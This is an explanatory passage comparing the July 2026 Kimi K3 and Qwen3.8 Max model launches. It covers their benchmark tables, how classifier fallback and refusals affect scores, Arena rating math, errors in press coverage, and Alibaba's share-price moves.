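Qwen also generates text faster because a small extra part of the model predicts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks these predictions all at once instead of producing each token in a separate step. In vLLM's tests of a 4-bit version, predicting three tokens ahead raised the speed for a single user from 133 to 304 tokens per second.

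The similarities go back well before July. Alibaba took Qwen3.8-Max's design from Qwen3.5, which it released in February with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* traces that model's mixed attention to Qwen3-Next. According to Qwen's GitHub page, Qwen3-Next came out in September 2025, ten months before K3. Alibaba and Moonshot had been developing the same basic idea in parallel, and for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba mainly made its version about six times larger.

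### Two versions under one name

In its July post, Alibaba promised a model that understands images and has open weights, but it delivered those features in separate versions. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and video. The downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, handles only text, and vLLM found no vision weights in its files. The hosted version can also answer without a reasoning stage, while the downloadable one always reasons first.

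The hosted and downloadable versions also differ in context length, though less than some coverage suggested. The hosted model takes a million tokens by default. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version handles 262,144 tokens as released and up to 1.01 million if the user extends it, although DeepLearning.AI wrote in an August article that it lacks the million-token window. Users can extend it by changing a setting, as described in vLLM's guide. The longer window takes more memory, so many people who run the model themselves will probably choose a lower limit.

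Although Qwen3.8-Max has fewer parameters than K3, its full-precision download is about three times as large. At two bytes per parameter, it is roughly 4.9 terabytes, while K3's mostly 4-bit files total nearly 1.6 terabytes. Alibaba also offers an 8-bit version of about 2.5 terabytes. Other developers have made 4-bit versions, one of which fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Moonshot trained K3 to cope with 4-bit rounding. If Alibaba did not do the same with Qwen3.8-Max, the 4-bit versions may lose some accuracy.

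Alibaba described the later stages of training only in outline. It used reinforcement learning on tasks from short jobs to ones lasting several days, and from single files to nested folders. It also varied the software the model worked through, presumably to keep it from depending on one set of tools. An automated system graded the results by running the code, judging text and images against written criteria, and having AI agents inspect the work. When DeepLearning.AI's article appeared, Alibaba had not released a technical report like Moonshot's. On August 24, Hanks could still find no detailed description of the training data and no knowledge cutoff date.

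## How did each company rank its model against GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5?

Moonshot AI wrote in its launch post that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that K3 consistently beat the other models the company had tested. It also listed among K3's limitations "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and those two models.

Three days later, Alibaba made a bolder but less specific claim. In the X post that Feng quoted, it called Qwen3.8 "comparable to leading frontier AI models, second only to Fable 5". The post didn't mention Sol or K3, but a model second only to Fable 5 must be ahead of both. Alibaba was therefore ranking Qwen3.8 above a model from Moonshot, which it partly owned. Ten days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) had described Sol as a close second to Fable 5, so Alibaba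 was in effect claiming Sol's place for Qwen3.8.

Hsiao (2026) noted in *Alibaba pitches Qwen3.8 Max as 'second only to Fable 5'* that Alibaba had compared its flagship with only one American system. Alibaba didn't name a test, and with no benchmark scores until August, readers couldn't tell what Qwen3.8 was supposed to be second at. According to Constantin, lead developer Shuai Bai made a stronger claim about multimodal understanding, saying that the model matched or beat leading proprietary systems.

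Both companies compared their models only with publicly available ones, which excluded Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5. RANE (2026), a geopolitical analysis firm, noted that the independent rankings of K3 also left out Mythos.

### Moonshot's benchmark table

Moonshot backed its claim with a table of 35 results. These are some of the main ones, as published on July 16. All are percentages or points out of 100, except the GDPval-AA rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons of models' work.

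| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (hard programming projects) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (Moonshot's own coding test) | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
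| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| AutomationBench (workflows in business software) | 30.8 | 29.1 | 29.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| HLE-Full, no tools (expert-level questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| OmniDocBench (reading documents) | 91.1 | 89.8 | 85.8 |

Across Moonshot's whole table, Fable 5 scored higher than K3 on 22 results and lower on 12, with one tie, which fits Moonshot's claim. More surprisingly, K3 scored higher than Sol on 19 of the 34 results that include both models and lower on only 14. Moonshot could have used these results to argue that K3 was ahead of Sol, but did not.

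There were good reasons to be cautious about K3's 19 wins over Sol. Five were by less than one point, and some tests appear twice in the table, with and without tools. Moonshot also chose which tests to include, and three of them were its own. The claim that K3 "consistently" beat the other models was mostly right, but Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of them, beat it on five results, including both versions of HLE-Full.

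The scores didn't all come from the same set-up. Moonshot ran K3's tests itself but took many of the rival scores from public leaderboards or the rivals' announcements. In agentic tests, a model needs a harness, the program that gives it tools and feeds back the results. K3 often ran in Moonshot's Kimi Code, while the Claude models usually ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. A good harness can raise a score, but the choice made little difference to K3 in the two tests where Moonshot reported its scores in two harnesses. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in a simple public harness. On Kimi Code Bench, it did slightly better in Claude Code (73.7) than in Kimi Code (72.9).

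Moonshot AI later corrected at least one figure. The July 16 table gave Fable 5 a score of 84.6 on Terminal-Bench, the same as Opus 4.8, which may have been a copying mistake. In the later model card, Moonshot AI raised Fable 5's score to 88.0 and left Opus 4.8's unchanged, cutting K3's lead over Fable 5 on that test from 3.7 points to 0.3.

### Rewriting code for AI chips

Moonshot also tested how well the models could speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention on an AI chip. Faster kernels make a model cheaper to train and run, so AI companies put a lot of engineering time into them.

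Each model worked alone on four tasks in an identical, isolated computing environment. It had up to 24 hours to find where the code was slow, rewrite it and measure the result. The tasks covered Kimi Delta Attention, Attention Residuals and a form of full attention, on Nvidia's H200 and a chip from another, unnamed vendor. Moonshot reported that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and did much better than Sol, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

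This is a realistic task, and the time limit gave the models room to try several approaches. But Moonshot invented two of the three mechanisms. Moonshot also says an early version of K3 did most of the company's kernel optimization late in the model's development, so it had a strong reason to make K3 good at this work. A third party ran the test on Fable 5, so whether the conditions matched depended on that party. Most of the models lost a little numerical precision in some runs, which Moonshot accepted as long as the results stayed within its tolerance.

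### How fallback affects the scores

Fable 5's results in both the table and the kernel test carry the label "with fallback". Opus 4.8 handled any requests that Anthropic's classifier blocked, so a score for Fable 5 can be a mixture of two models' work. If a fraction $f$ of the tasks fall back, the overall score is roughly:

$$S = (1-f)\,S_{\text{Fable}} + f\,S_{\text{Opus}}$$

Here $S_{\text{Fable}}$ is the average on the tasks that Fable 5 did itself, and $S_{\text{Opus}}$ is the average on the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. The formula is approximate because Opus 4.8 can take over partway through a task.

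The clearest case is SWE-Marathon, where K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35. Moonshot disclosed in the model card that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 on 35% of the tasks, and acknowledged that this might have lowered Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 scored 40 on the whole test. If it also averaged 40 on the tasks it took over, Fable 5 averaged about 32 on the rest, below K3's overall score. If those tasks all scored zero, Fable 5 averaged about 54 on the rest, above K3's overall score. The published figures are compatible with either, so K3's win is weak evidence of which model is better at long programming tasks.

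Refusals similarly complicate Sol's score on Kimi Code Bench, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. Sol's safeguards led it to refuse 10 of the 80 tasks. If Moonshot counted those as failures, Sol averaged about 74 on the other 70 (64.8 × 80 ÷ 70), slightly above K3's 72.9 on the full set. Refusals could therefore account for K3's entire eight-point lead over Sol. Fable 5 had 13 fallbacks and one refusal on the same test and still came first.

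The effect also appears in tests that Moonshot didn't run. On the public leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of agentic work, Fable 5 scored 25.7 and K3 scored 28.3. Fable 5 ran below its highest reasoning effort, and 40% of its tasks were marked as downgraded.

Scores with fallback are a reasonable guide to the service Fable 5 customers pay for, because those customers get the fallbacks too. The scores are a worse guide to how capable Anthropic's underlying model is, and so to how far Moonshot had caught up.

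### Third or fourth on the Artificial Analysis index?

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes an earlier version of the index as an average of ten benchmarks. The July version used nine, including tests of professional work, programming and science questions. In July, Sol scored 59 and K3 scored 57. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, which uses the later version 4.3, gives Sol 47 and K3 44. Sol was still ahead, and both scores were lower because the index had changed, not because the models had become worse.

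Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put K3 third overall in July. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, gives the scores to one decimal place:

| Model | Index score (version 4.1) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 |

This is the order Moonshot had claimed. Artificial Analysis (2026) called K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and Sol. It had no index score for Qwen3.8 in July. Qwen3.8 would have needed a score between 58.9 and 59.9 to fit Alibaba's description. Fable 5's score also involves fallback, since Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it with Opus 4.8 as its fallback model.

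Some reports put K3 fourth instead because the index lists different effort levels of the same model as separate entries, including six for Sol. *Kimi K3 Benchmark Breakdown* (2026), by Kylon, a company that sells AI agents, explained that K3 was fourth by configuration but effectively third by model family. The extra entry above K3 was presumably a second setting of Fable 5 or Sol. A ranking of models should count each rival once, so third is the better answer.

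That answer was correct for about a week, until Anthropic made Claude Opus 5 generally available on July 24, according to Future AGI (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Opus 5 scored 61 on the index, so K3 was now fourth among models too. Lv (2026) correctly ranked it fourth on July 28 in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, but Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) still ranked it third a day later.

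K3's results on individual tests varied much more than its overall rank suggests. It came first on Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, with 53%. Moonshot's table lists 30.8 for a different version of the test. On AA-Briefcase, which involves long office projects with thousands of input files, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1,543 on July 21, behind Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of Sol at 1,501. The evaluator described K3 as "second only to Fable 5" on this test, by coincidence the same words Alibaba had used for Qwen3.8 two days earlier. K3 did well on correctness and analysis in these projects, but Sol's documents, slides and spreadsheets looked much better.

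K3 also made up more answers than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. On a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy rose from 33% to 46%, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

K3's best-known result was first place for front-end code on Arena on launch day. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* gives K3's rating as 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and Sol at 1,618.

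These ratings come from votes in a front-end contest, which Willison described in *WebDev Arena*. A visitor types a request for a web page or small app, and the site sends it to two randomly chosen models. The visitor sees the results side by side and picks the better one without knowing which model made which.

Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. This statistical method gives each competitor a single rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, the formula is:

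$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

- $P(A \text{ beats } B)$ is the probability that a voter prefers model A's result, leaving ties aside.
- $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings.

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. If there are only two models and A wins 57 votes out of 100, A's rating should be about 49 points above B's ($400 \times \log_{10}(57/43)$). With many models, the search fits all the results at once, so it can compare two models that voters have rarely seen together, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models.

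The formula also converts a rating lead into an expected share of votes. For a lead of 50 points, $10^{-50/400}$ is about 0.75, and $1/(1+0.75)$ is about 0.57, so the higher-rated model should win about 57% of the votes. K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 also comes to about 57%, and its 61-point lead over Sol comes to 59%. Voters would still choose the other model's page in more than four out of ten contests in each pairing. K3's lead over its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, was larger. Kylon gives K2.6 a rating of 1,515, so K3 should beat it 72% of the time.

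*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that the launch-day rating was preliminary. Neurohive later gave K3 a rating of 1,678 and Fable 5 a rating of 1,634, which lowers K3's expected win rate against Fable 5 only from 57% to 56%.

First place in this contest reflects a fairly narrow skill. Voters see the finished page, so they can judge how it looks and whether the buttons work, but they may not notice hard-to-maintain code. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and Kylon lists Fable 5 as the leader. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* judged K3 far behind in advanced mathematics, reporting that it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems run by the research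 group Epoch AI.

### Errors in the coverage

The worst error was in *Chinese AI models by Moonshot, Alibaba ramp up pressure on Silicon Valley* (Sunil, 2026), which reported that Alibaba had compared Qwen3.8-Max with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. According to the article, the model beat the first two on several benchmarks and was "approaching" Opus 4.1 in coding.

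All three models date from 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 about 15 months before the Qwen preview. Alibaba's July 19 announcement named Fable 5 and included no benchmark scores. The two accounts contradict each other, since a model still approaching Opus 4.1 would not be close to second place in July 2026. Sunil's article cites no source for the comparison. Its warning that nobody had independently verified the results implies that Alibaba had published some.

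Mistakes about K3 were smaller and mostly overstated its performance. The headline in Fortune (2026) put K3 in "Fable-level territory", although Moonshot had said that K3 trailed Fable 5. "Near Fable level" would have been fair for the index score but too generous for HLE-Full, where K3 was almost ten points behind. TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test* understated K3's result, crediting it with beating Fable 5 in five front-end categories when it ranked first in six of the seven, all but games.

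## Why did Alibaba's shares rise the next day?

Alibaba's shares rose on Monday, July 20, largely because the whole Hong Kong market did. The Qwen3.8 preview probably helped, especially in the morning, but by the close Alibaba had gained only slightly more than similar companies. Some reports also credited Apple's plans to use Qwen in China, but that news was five days old.

### The figures for July 20

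Alibaba's shares trade in Hong Kong and New York. Hong Kong is 12 hours ahead of New York in July, so investors there reacted first to Sunday's preview.

| | Hong Kong time | New York time | Change in Alibaba's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong opens | 9:30 am Monday | 9:30 pm Sunday | about +3% |
| Highest point so far | by 1:10 pm | by 1:10 am Monday | +5.6% |
| Early afternoon in Hong Kong | 1:10 pm | 1:10 am | +5.2% |
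| Hong Kong closes | 4 pm | 4 am | +3.7% |
| New York premarket | before 9:30 pm | before 9:30 am | +3.97% |
| New York closes | 4 am Tuesday | 4 pm | more than +4% |

The figures up to 1:10 pm come from the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *異動股丨阿里升半成* (2026) and a headline linked from it. The Hong Kong close is from *港股收评* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中金在线, and the New York close is from the same site's *全球市场* (2026). Constantin and Quartz (2026) both put the peak at 5.4%, probably because their figure is from slightly earlier in the day.

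The premarket figure comes from *Why Is Alibaba Stock Gaining Monday?*, a story on Webull by the financial news service Benzinga. Premarket trading runs from 4 am to 9:30 am, before the American exchanges open. Fewer people trade then, so one large order can move the price more than usual, and the gain may change or disappear by the time the market opens.

The percentages also start from different prices. Monday's change is measured from each exchange's own Friday close, and New York closed 12 hours after Hong Kong.

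But the two gains are not independent evidence of what investors thought. Each American share represents eight Hong Kong shares, and traders can profit by closing any gap between the two prices. Alibaba's Hong Kong close works out at about HK$116.7, so eight shares cost just under $120, and the premarket price in New York was $119.53. American buyers had therefore mostly matched a rise that had already happened in Hong Kong.

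Alibaba's shares had also fallen 2.14% in the session before the preview, according to *Alibaba Stock Jumps After Company Previews Powerful New AI Model* (Raghunath, 2026). The subsequent rise of just over 4% therefore left them only about 2% higher over the two sessions.

### When did the Apple news come out?

On Wednesday, July 15, China's internet regulator put Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, on its list of approved services. Apple had announced the features in 2024 but could not offer them in China without this approval. Alibaba confirmed the same day that Qwen would be part of the service on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and headsets in China (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). Users would be able to use Qwen to process and generate text and images without opening a separate app. Baidu, another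 Chinese technology company, was also working with Apple on the features.

Alibaba's shares were up nearly 6% in premarket trading by 5:25 am in New York that Wednesday, according to the Chinese news service 财闻's *阿里千问将作为AI能力集成至苹果智能！* (2026). Premarket figures change quickly, and Tolomia gives a rise of about 4% before the market opened. In Hong Kong on Thursday morning, Alibaba and Baidu were both up more than 4%, while an index of technology shares was up 3%, according to 财闻's *苹果AI国行合作落地* (2026).

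The rally then stopped. Alibaba slipped 0.17% in New York on Thursday, July 16, even though an index of Chinese companies listed there rose 1.79%, according to *热门中概股多数上涨* (2026), from the business news outlet 第一财经. Alibaba fell another 2.14% on Friday. New York investors had already had three full sessions to act on the Apple news by Monday, so the news is unlikely to explain much of that day's rise.

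The Apple and Qwen stories became linked because reporters were still writing about both. Benzinga's article on Monday mentioned the "recently" approved Apple service and cited a Bloomberg report from Sunday. Raghunath suggests that the Apple deal produced a sharper premarket jump than the Qwen preview did. That may well be true, but the jumps happened on different days, so the comparison doesn't show that the Apple deal helped cause the second one.

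### How much of the rise was Alibaba's own?

At midday on July 20, Alibaba was up just over 5%, while the Hang Seng index, which tracks the largest companies listed in Hong Kong, was up 2.07%, according to 第一财经's *港股午盘｜恒指涨2.07% 阿里巴巴涨超5%* (2026). Subtracting the index's gain from Alibaba's leaves about 3 percentage points for Alibaba's own news, though this estimate depends heavily on the time of day and on what Alibaba is compared with.

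| Compared with | Its rise by midday | Alibaba's lead at midday | Its rise at the close | Alibaba's lead at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng index | 2.07% | about 3 points | 2.36% | 1.3 points |
| Hang Seng Tech index | 2.91% | about 2 points | 2.79% | 0.9 points |
| Tencent | nearly 4% | about 1 point | 3.5% | 0.2 points |

Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging app, is the closest match to Alibaba in size and type of business. It had no part in the Qwen preview but rose almost as much as Alibaba by the close. The video company Kuaishou and the games company NetEase both rose more than Alibaba, gaining over 4%.

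The rally also extended beyond technology. The oil producer CNOOC gained 5.19% and China Construction Bank 4.34%, according to 新华网's *港股20日涨2.36% 收报25143.05点* (2026). Much of the rally was a recovery from Friday, when the Hang Seng lost 446 points. Monday's close was only about 0.5% above Thursday's.

The subtraction is approximate partly because Alibaba is itself in the index. When its shares rise, they pull up the number that is supposed to represent everyone else. The rise in the other companies is:

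$$r_O = \frac{r_M - w\,r_A}{1-w}$$

- $r_O$ is the average rise of the other companies in the index.
- $r_M$ is the rise of the whole index.
- $r_A$ is Alibaba's rise.
- $w$ is Alibaba's share of the index.

If Alibaba makes up 8% of the Hang Seng, for example, the other companies in the index rose about 1.8% by midday, compared with 2.07% for the whole index. Alibaba's lead over those companies was then 3.2 percentage points, slightly more than its 2.9-point lead over the index.

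A larger uncertainty is how strongly Alibaba usually responds to the market. Simple subtraction assumes that it normally rises 1% when the index rises 1%. Analysts who study share-price reactions usually allow for a different ratio, called beta ($\beta$):

$$\text{own move} = r_A - \beta\,r_M$$

If Alibaba's shares typically move 1.5% for each 1% move in the index, the part of their move not explained by the index was about 1.9 percentage points at midday and close to zero by the end of the day. The 1.5% figure is only an illustration, but technology shares often swing more than an index that includes banks and telephone companies.

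In New York on July 20, Alibaba's lead over its closest peers was again about a point, as Tencent and the online retailer JD.com each rose more than 3%. Its lead over the wider market was larger. The S&P 500 fell 0.19%, and the Nasdaq Golden Dragon index of Chinese companies rose only 0.9%, more than 3 points less than Alibaba. But the Golden Dragon index includes electric-car makers such as XPeng and NIO, which fell that day.

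None of these calculations can separate Qwen's effect on Alibaba's shares from Apple's. Subtracting the market's movement removes what affected all the companies, but leaves in everything specific to Alibaba. The dates are better evidence, and they favor Qwen as the explanation.

Trading by mainland Chinese investors also suggests some real interest in Alibaba. On July 20, they sold HK$5.96 billion more in Hong Kong shares than they bought through Stock Connect, which links the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges. Yet they bought a net HK$1.86 billion of Alibaba, more than of any other company, while Tencent was among the shares they sold most, according to Webull. This fits the idea that the preview drew buyers to Alibaba in particular, though they may have had other reasons to buy.

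### Why rival AI companies fell

While Alibaba's shares rose, those of Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which are also listed in Hong Kong, fell. Zhipu's shares were down more than 20% at one point on Friday, July 17, the day after Kimi K3 came out. On Monday, after Alibaba had also announced Qwen3.8, Zhipu's shares fell another 19% and MiniMax's fell more than 10%, as 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指涨2.36%* (2026) reported.

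The likely reason is that these companies depend on selling their own models. A strong new model from a rival can take their customers or force them to cut prices, and open weights increase that pressure. Alibaba faces the same competition but also has its shopping and cloud businesses.

This contrast may not mean much. Friday's fall came during a wider sell-off in Hong Kong. Zhipu's shares then rose nearly 37% on Tuesday, according to Zhitong Finance's *Hong Kong stocks closed (07.21)*. That more than reversed Monday's loss of about a fifth and left the shares about a tenth above Friday's close. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough about Zhipu in two days to justify both moves. Shares like these can move sharply on changes of mood, so a single day's fall is weak evidence of how much damage K3 or Qwen3.8 would do to the business.

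### What K3 could be worth to Alibaba

If Kimi K3 succeeds, Alibaba could gain through its stake in Moonshot and through its cloud business, since customers who rent its servers pay whether they run Kimi or Qwen.

东方财富网's *国产大模型密集上新 阿里港股一度涨超5%* (2026) reported that people in the industry saw Alibaba's promise of open weights for Qwen3.8 as a strategic move to open its computing business to outsiders. On this view, as in the cloud argument, Alibaba gives up some control over its best model to attract more customers for its servers.

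Citi analysts also thought in August that the rapid succession of new models was leading businesses to choose the best model and price for each task instead of committing to one supplier, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). This could weaken customers' loyalty to Qwen, but Alibaba could still sell them the computing services they need to run other models.

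Moonshot's value affects Alibaba's share price less than the size of the stake might suggest. Alibaba was worth roughly $285 billion at $120 a share, so a 1% rise adds nearly $3 billion. If Alibaba still owned 24% to 36% of Moonshot, the startup's value would have to increase by $8 billion to $12 billion to justify that rise, or 23% to 34% of its $35 billion valuation. K3 might have been good enough news to justify that increase, but investors had known about it since the previous Thursday.

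News came on Monday that the software company Chinasoft International had signed an agreement to share token revenue with Moonshot, and Chinasoft's shares rose nearly 23%, according to the financial site 金融界's *港股收评* (2026). Investors were willing to pay more for a connection to Kimi, and some may have bought Alibaba's shares for the same reason.

The Chinese broker CITIC Securities also made a broader argument for Chinese internet shares. It said investors had spent the past year buying companies that supply AI infrastructure, such as chips, and were now turning to those that could earn money from using AI. It expected this change, along with recovering profits, to help Hong Kong's internet companies. The argument applies equally to Alibaba and Tencent, which is consistent with their similar gains on July 20.

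Benzinga's article also gave an average analyst forecast of $192.67 for Alibaba's American shares, about 60% above Monday's premarket price. The recent forecast changes it listed were all from mid-May, two months before K3 and the Qwen preview, so the average is a poor guide to what analysts thought of either.

### Bigger moves in July and August

Alibaba's largest share gain of the month came on July 8, for reasons unrelated to a new model. Its Hong Kong shares rose 12%, their best day of the year until then (Feng, 2026, *Why Alibaba shares just scored their strongest gains in Hong Kong*). UBS and Jefferies had forecast that revenue growth would accelerate from 3% in the previous quarter to 9% in the June quarter. Investors were also optimistic about Alibaba's AI revenue and its chip business, T-Head.

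Market conditions also helped lift Alibaba's shares that day. In *Hong Kong Stocks Rebound as Investors Rebalance Portfolios*, Qin described investors moving from South Korean chip makers, whose shares were falling, into neglected Hong Kong technology companies. This shift had started more than a week before either model launch.

Alibaba's general release of Qwen3.8 Max on August 3 was a better test of how a model affects its share price. Its Hong Kong shares rose 7%, while the Hang Seng gained 0.5% and the technology index 1%, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026). Its New York shares were up 4.5% before the market opened.

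| Date | Main news about Alibaba | Alibaba in Hong Kong | Hang Seng index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Forecasts of faster revenue growth | +12% | +3.0% | 9 points |
| July 20 | Preview of Qwen3.8 Max | +3.7% | +2.4% | 1.3 points |
| August 3 | General release of Qwen3.8 Max | +7% | +0.5% | 6.5 points |

The August rise is much harder to attribute to the market, since a worldwide fall in AI-related shares was pulling down chip companies in mainland China that day. After subtracting the index's change, it was also about five times as large as the July rise. Unlike the preview, the August release came with benchmark scores and an ordinary API. Investors may have been waiting for evidence that the model was good and could earn money.

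The July gain did not last long either. Alibaba's shares fell 1.97% in New York on July 21 (第一财经, *热门中概股以跌为主*, 2026). On July 24 they fell more than 4% in Hong Kong, while the Hang Seng lost less than 1% (第一财经, *港股收盘｜恒生科技指数跌1.47% 阿里巴巴跌超4%*, 2026). That fall alone was larger than the rise on July 20.

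## Did later tests support Alibaba's claim to second place?

Later tests did not support the claim overall. In August, Qwen3.8 Max was second to Fable 5 at understanding images and close to second in professional work, but several models beat it in chat, web design and broad overall scores. Alibaba's claim was about the July preview, and only one outside test of that version seems to be public.

Alibaba didn't repeat the claim in its press statement of August 3. Instead, it cited three rankings on Arena, the public voting site: fifth for text, second for vision and fourth for front-end code.

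### Alibaba's benchmark table

With the general release, Alibaba also published the scores that had been missing in July. The main table compares Qwen3.8 Max with Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max on 31 tests. These are some of the results, all percentages or points out of 100:

| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.8 Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Write the code for published AI research | 93.0 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
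| IFBench | Follow exact instructions about the form of an answer | 82.8 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| PRBench-Finance | Answer professional finance questions | 58.3 | 55.8 | 55.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 86.1 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in a command line | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| CoWorkBench | Complete long tasks in law, finance, medicine and other fields | 74.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 |
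| JobBench | Do tasks from various jobs | 53.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix problems in existing software | 67.7 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| FrontierSWE | Complete hard programming projects | 73.5 | 88.8 | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Carry out software engineering tasks | 56.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| HLE | Answer expert-level questions without tools | 43.6 | 53.3 | 47.2 |

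All the rows except OSWorld-Verified are from Qwen's model card. Alibaba put OSWorld-Verified in a separate table of image and video tests. The OSWorld-Verified scores for Qwen and Fable 5 are from Wallstreetcn's *性能与Anthropic Fable 5相当！阿里巴巴发布千问3.8-MAX，2.4万亿个参数，长程自动编程表现出色*, and Sol's is from Labellerr's *Qwen3.8 Max vs GPT-5.6 Sol & Kimi K3*.

Fable 5 beat Qwen on 17 of the 26 tests in the main table with scores for both, lost on seven and tied on two, so Wallstreetcn's headline was too generous in calling Qwen's performance comparable. Qwen was much closer to Sol, with 13 wins, 14 losses and one tie. Of the 24 tests with scores for all four leading models, only five, including JobBench and CoWorkBench, had Fable 5 first and Qwen second.

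One of Qwen's best results was on PaperBench, but Alibaba ran a version that grades only the code. The full test also checks whether running the code reproduces the paper's findings.

Alibaba also published five demonstrations of very long tasks, which *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max* (van Weelie, 2026) describes. In one, the model worked for 24 hours on a public contest in classifying customer-service conversations and beat 458 of 526 human teams. Alibaba said it "outperformed human participants", but it did not beat the other 68 teams. In another, the model ran a simulated online shop for a year and turned 100,000 yuan into 416,252, 38% more than the runner-up, GLM-5.2. Either the American models did worse than GLM-5.2 or Alibaba didn't include them, so the result is weak evidence for the model's overall rank.

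### Why the table can't decide who was second

In a simple average of the 22 tests in the main table with percentage scores for all three models, Fable 5 scores 68.2, Qwen 65.5 and Sol 65.3. That would put Qwen second by about a quarter of a point. But three of the tests are Alibaba's own, and without them Sol is second by half a point.

A plain average also treats every test as equally important, which few users would want. A weighted average lets the user decide how much each test counts:

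$$A = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are a model's scores on three tests, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the weights, which add up to 1. With three rows from Alibaba's table, the weights decide who is second:

| | Fable 5 | Qwen3.8 Max | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 57.4 | 53.4 | 45.4 | Qwen |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 70.0 | 56.6 | 73.0 | Fable 5 |
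| PaperBench | 88.8 | 93.0 | 90.5 | Sol |
| Average with equal weights | 72.1 | 67.7 | 69.6 | Sol |
| Average with half the weight on JobBench | 68.4 | 64.1 | 63.6 | Qwen |

Qwen moves into second place if JobBench gets more than about 46% of the weight and the other two tests split the rest equally. An office that mainly wants help with paperwork might reasonably weight the tests this way. A software company would probably give DeepSWE more weight, which would put Sol clearly in second place.

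The models also ran in different programs on SkillsBench, with the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen in OpenCode. On DeepSWE, Alibaba tried two programs and reported the higher score. Qwen did best in Claude Code, so the results don't depend on Alibaba's own tools.

On Terminal-Bench, Alibaba compared its average for Qwen with the best published scores it could find for the other models. It credits Fable 5's 84.6 to Artificial Analysis, so the same number in Moonshot's July table may not have been a copying mistake. With Moonshot's later figure of 88.0 for Fable 5, Qwen would drop from second to third.

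Alibaba ran many of the tests itself, and some required judgment. It corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and retested all the models, so those scores may differ from results published elsewhere. AI models graded some of the answers, though Alibaba's model did not grade its own answers. Claude Opus 4.6 graded PaperBench, and a Gemini model graded two other tests. Fallback may also have affected some of Fable 5's scores.

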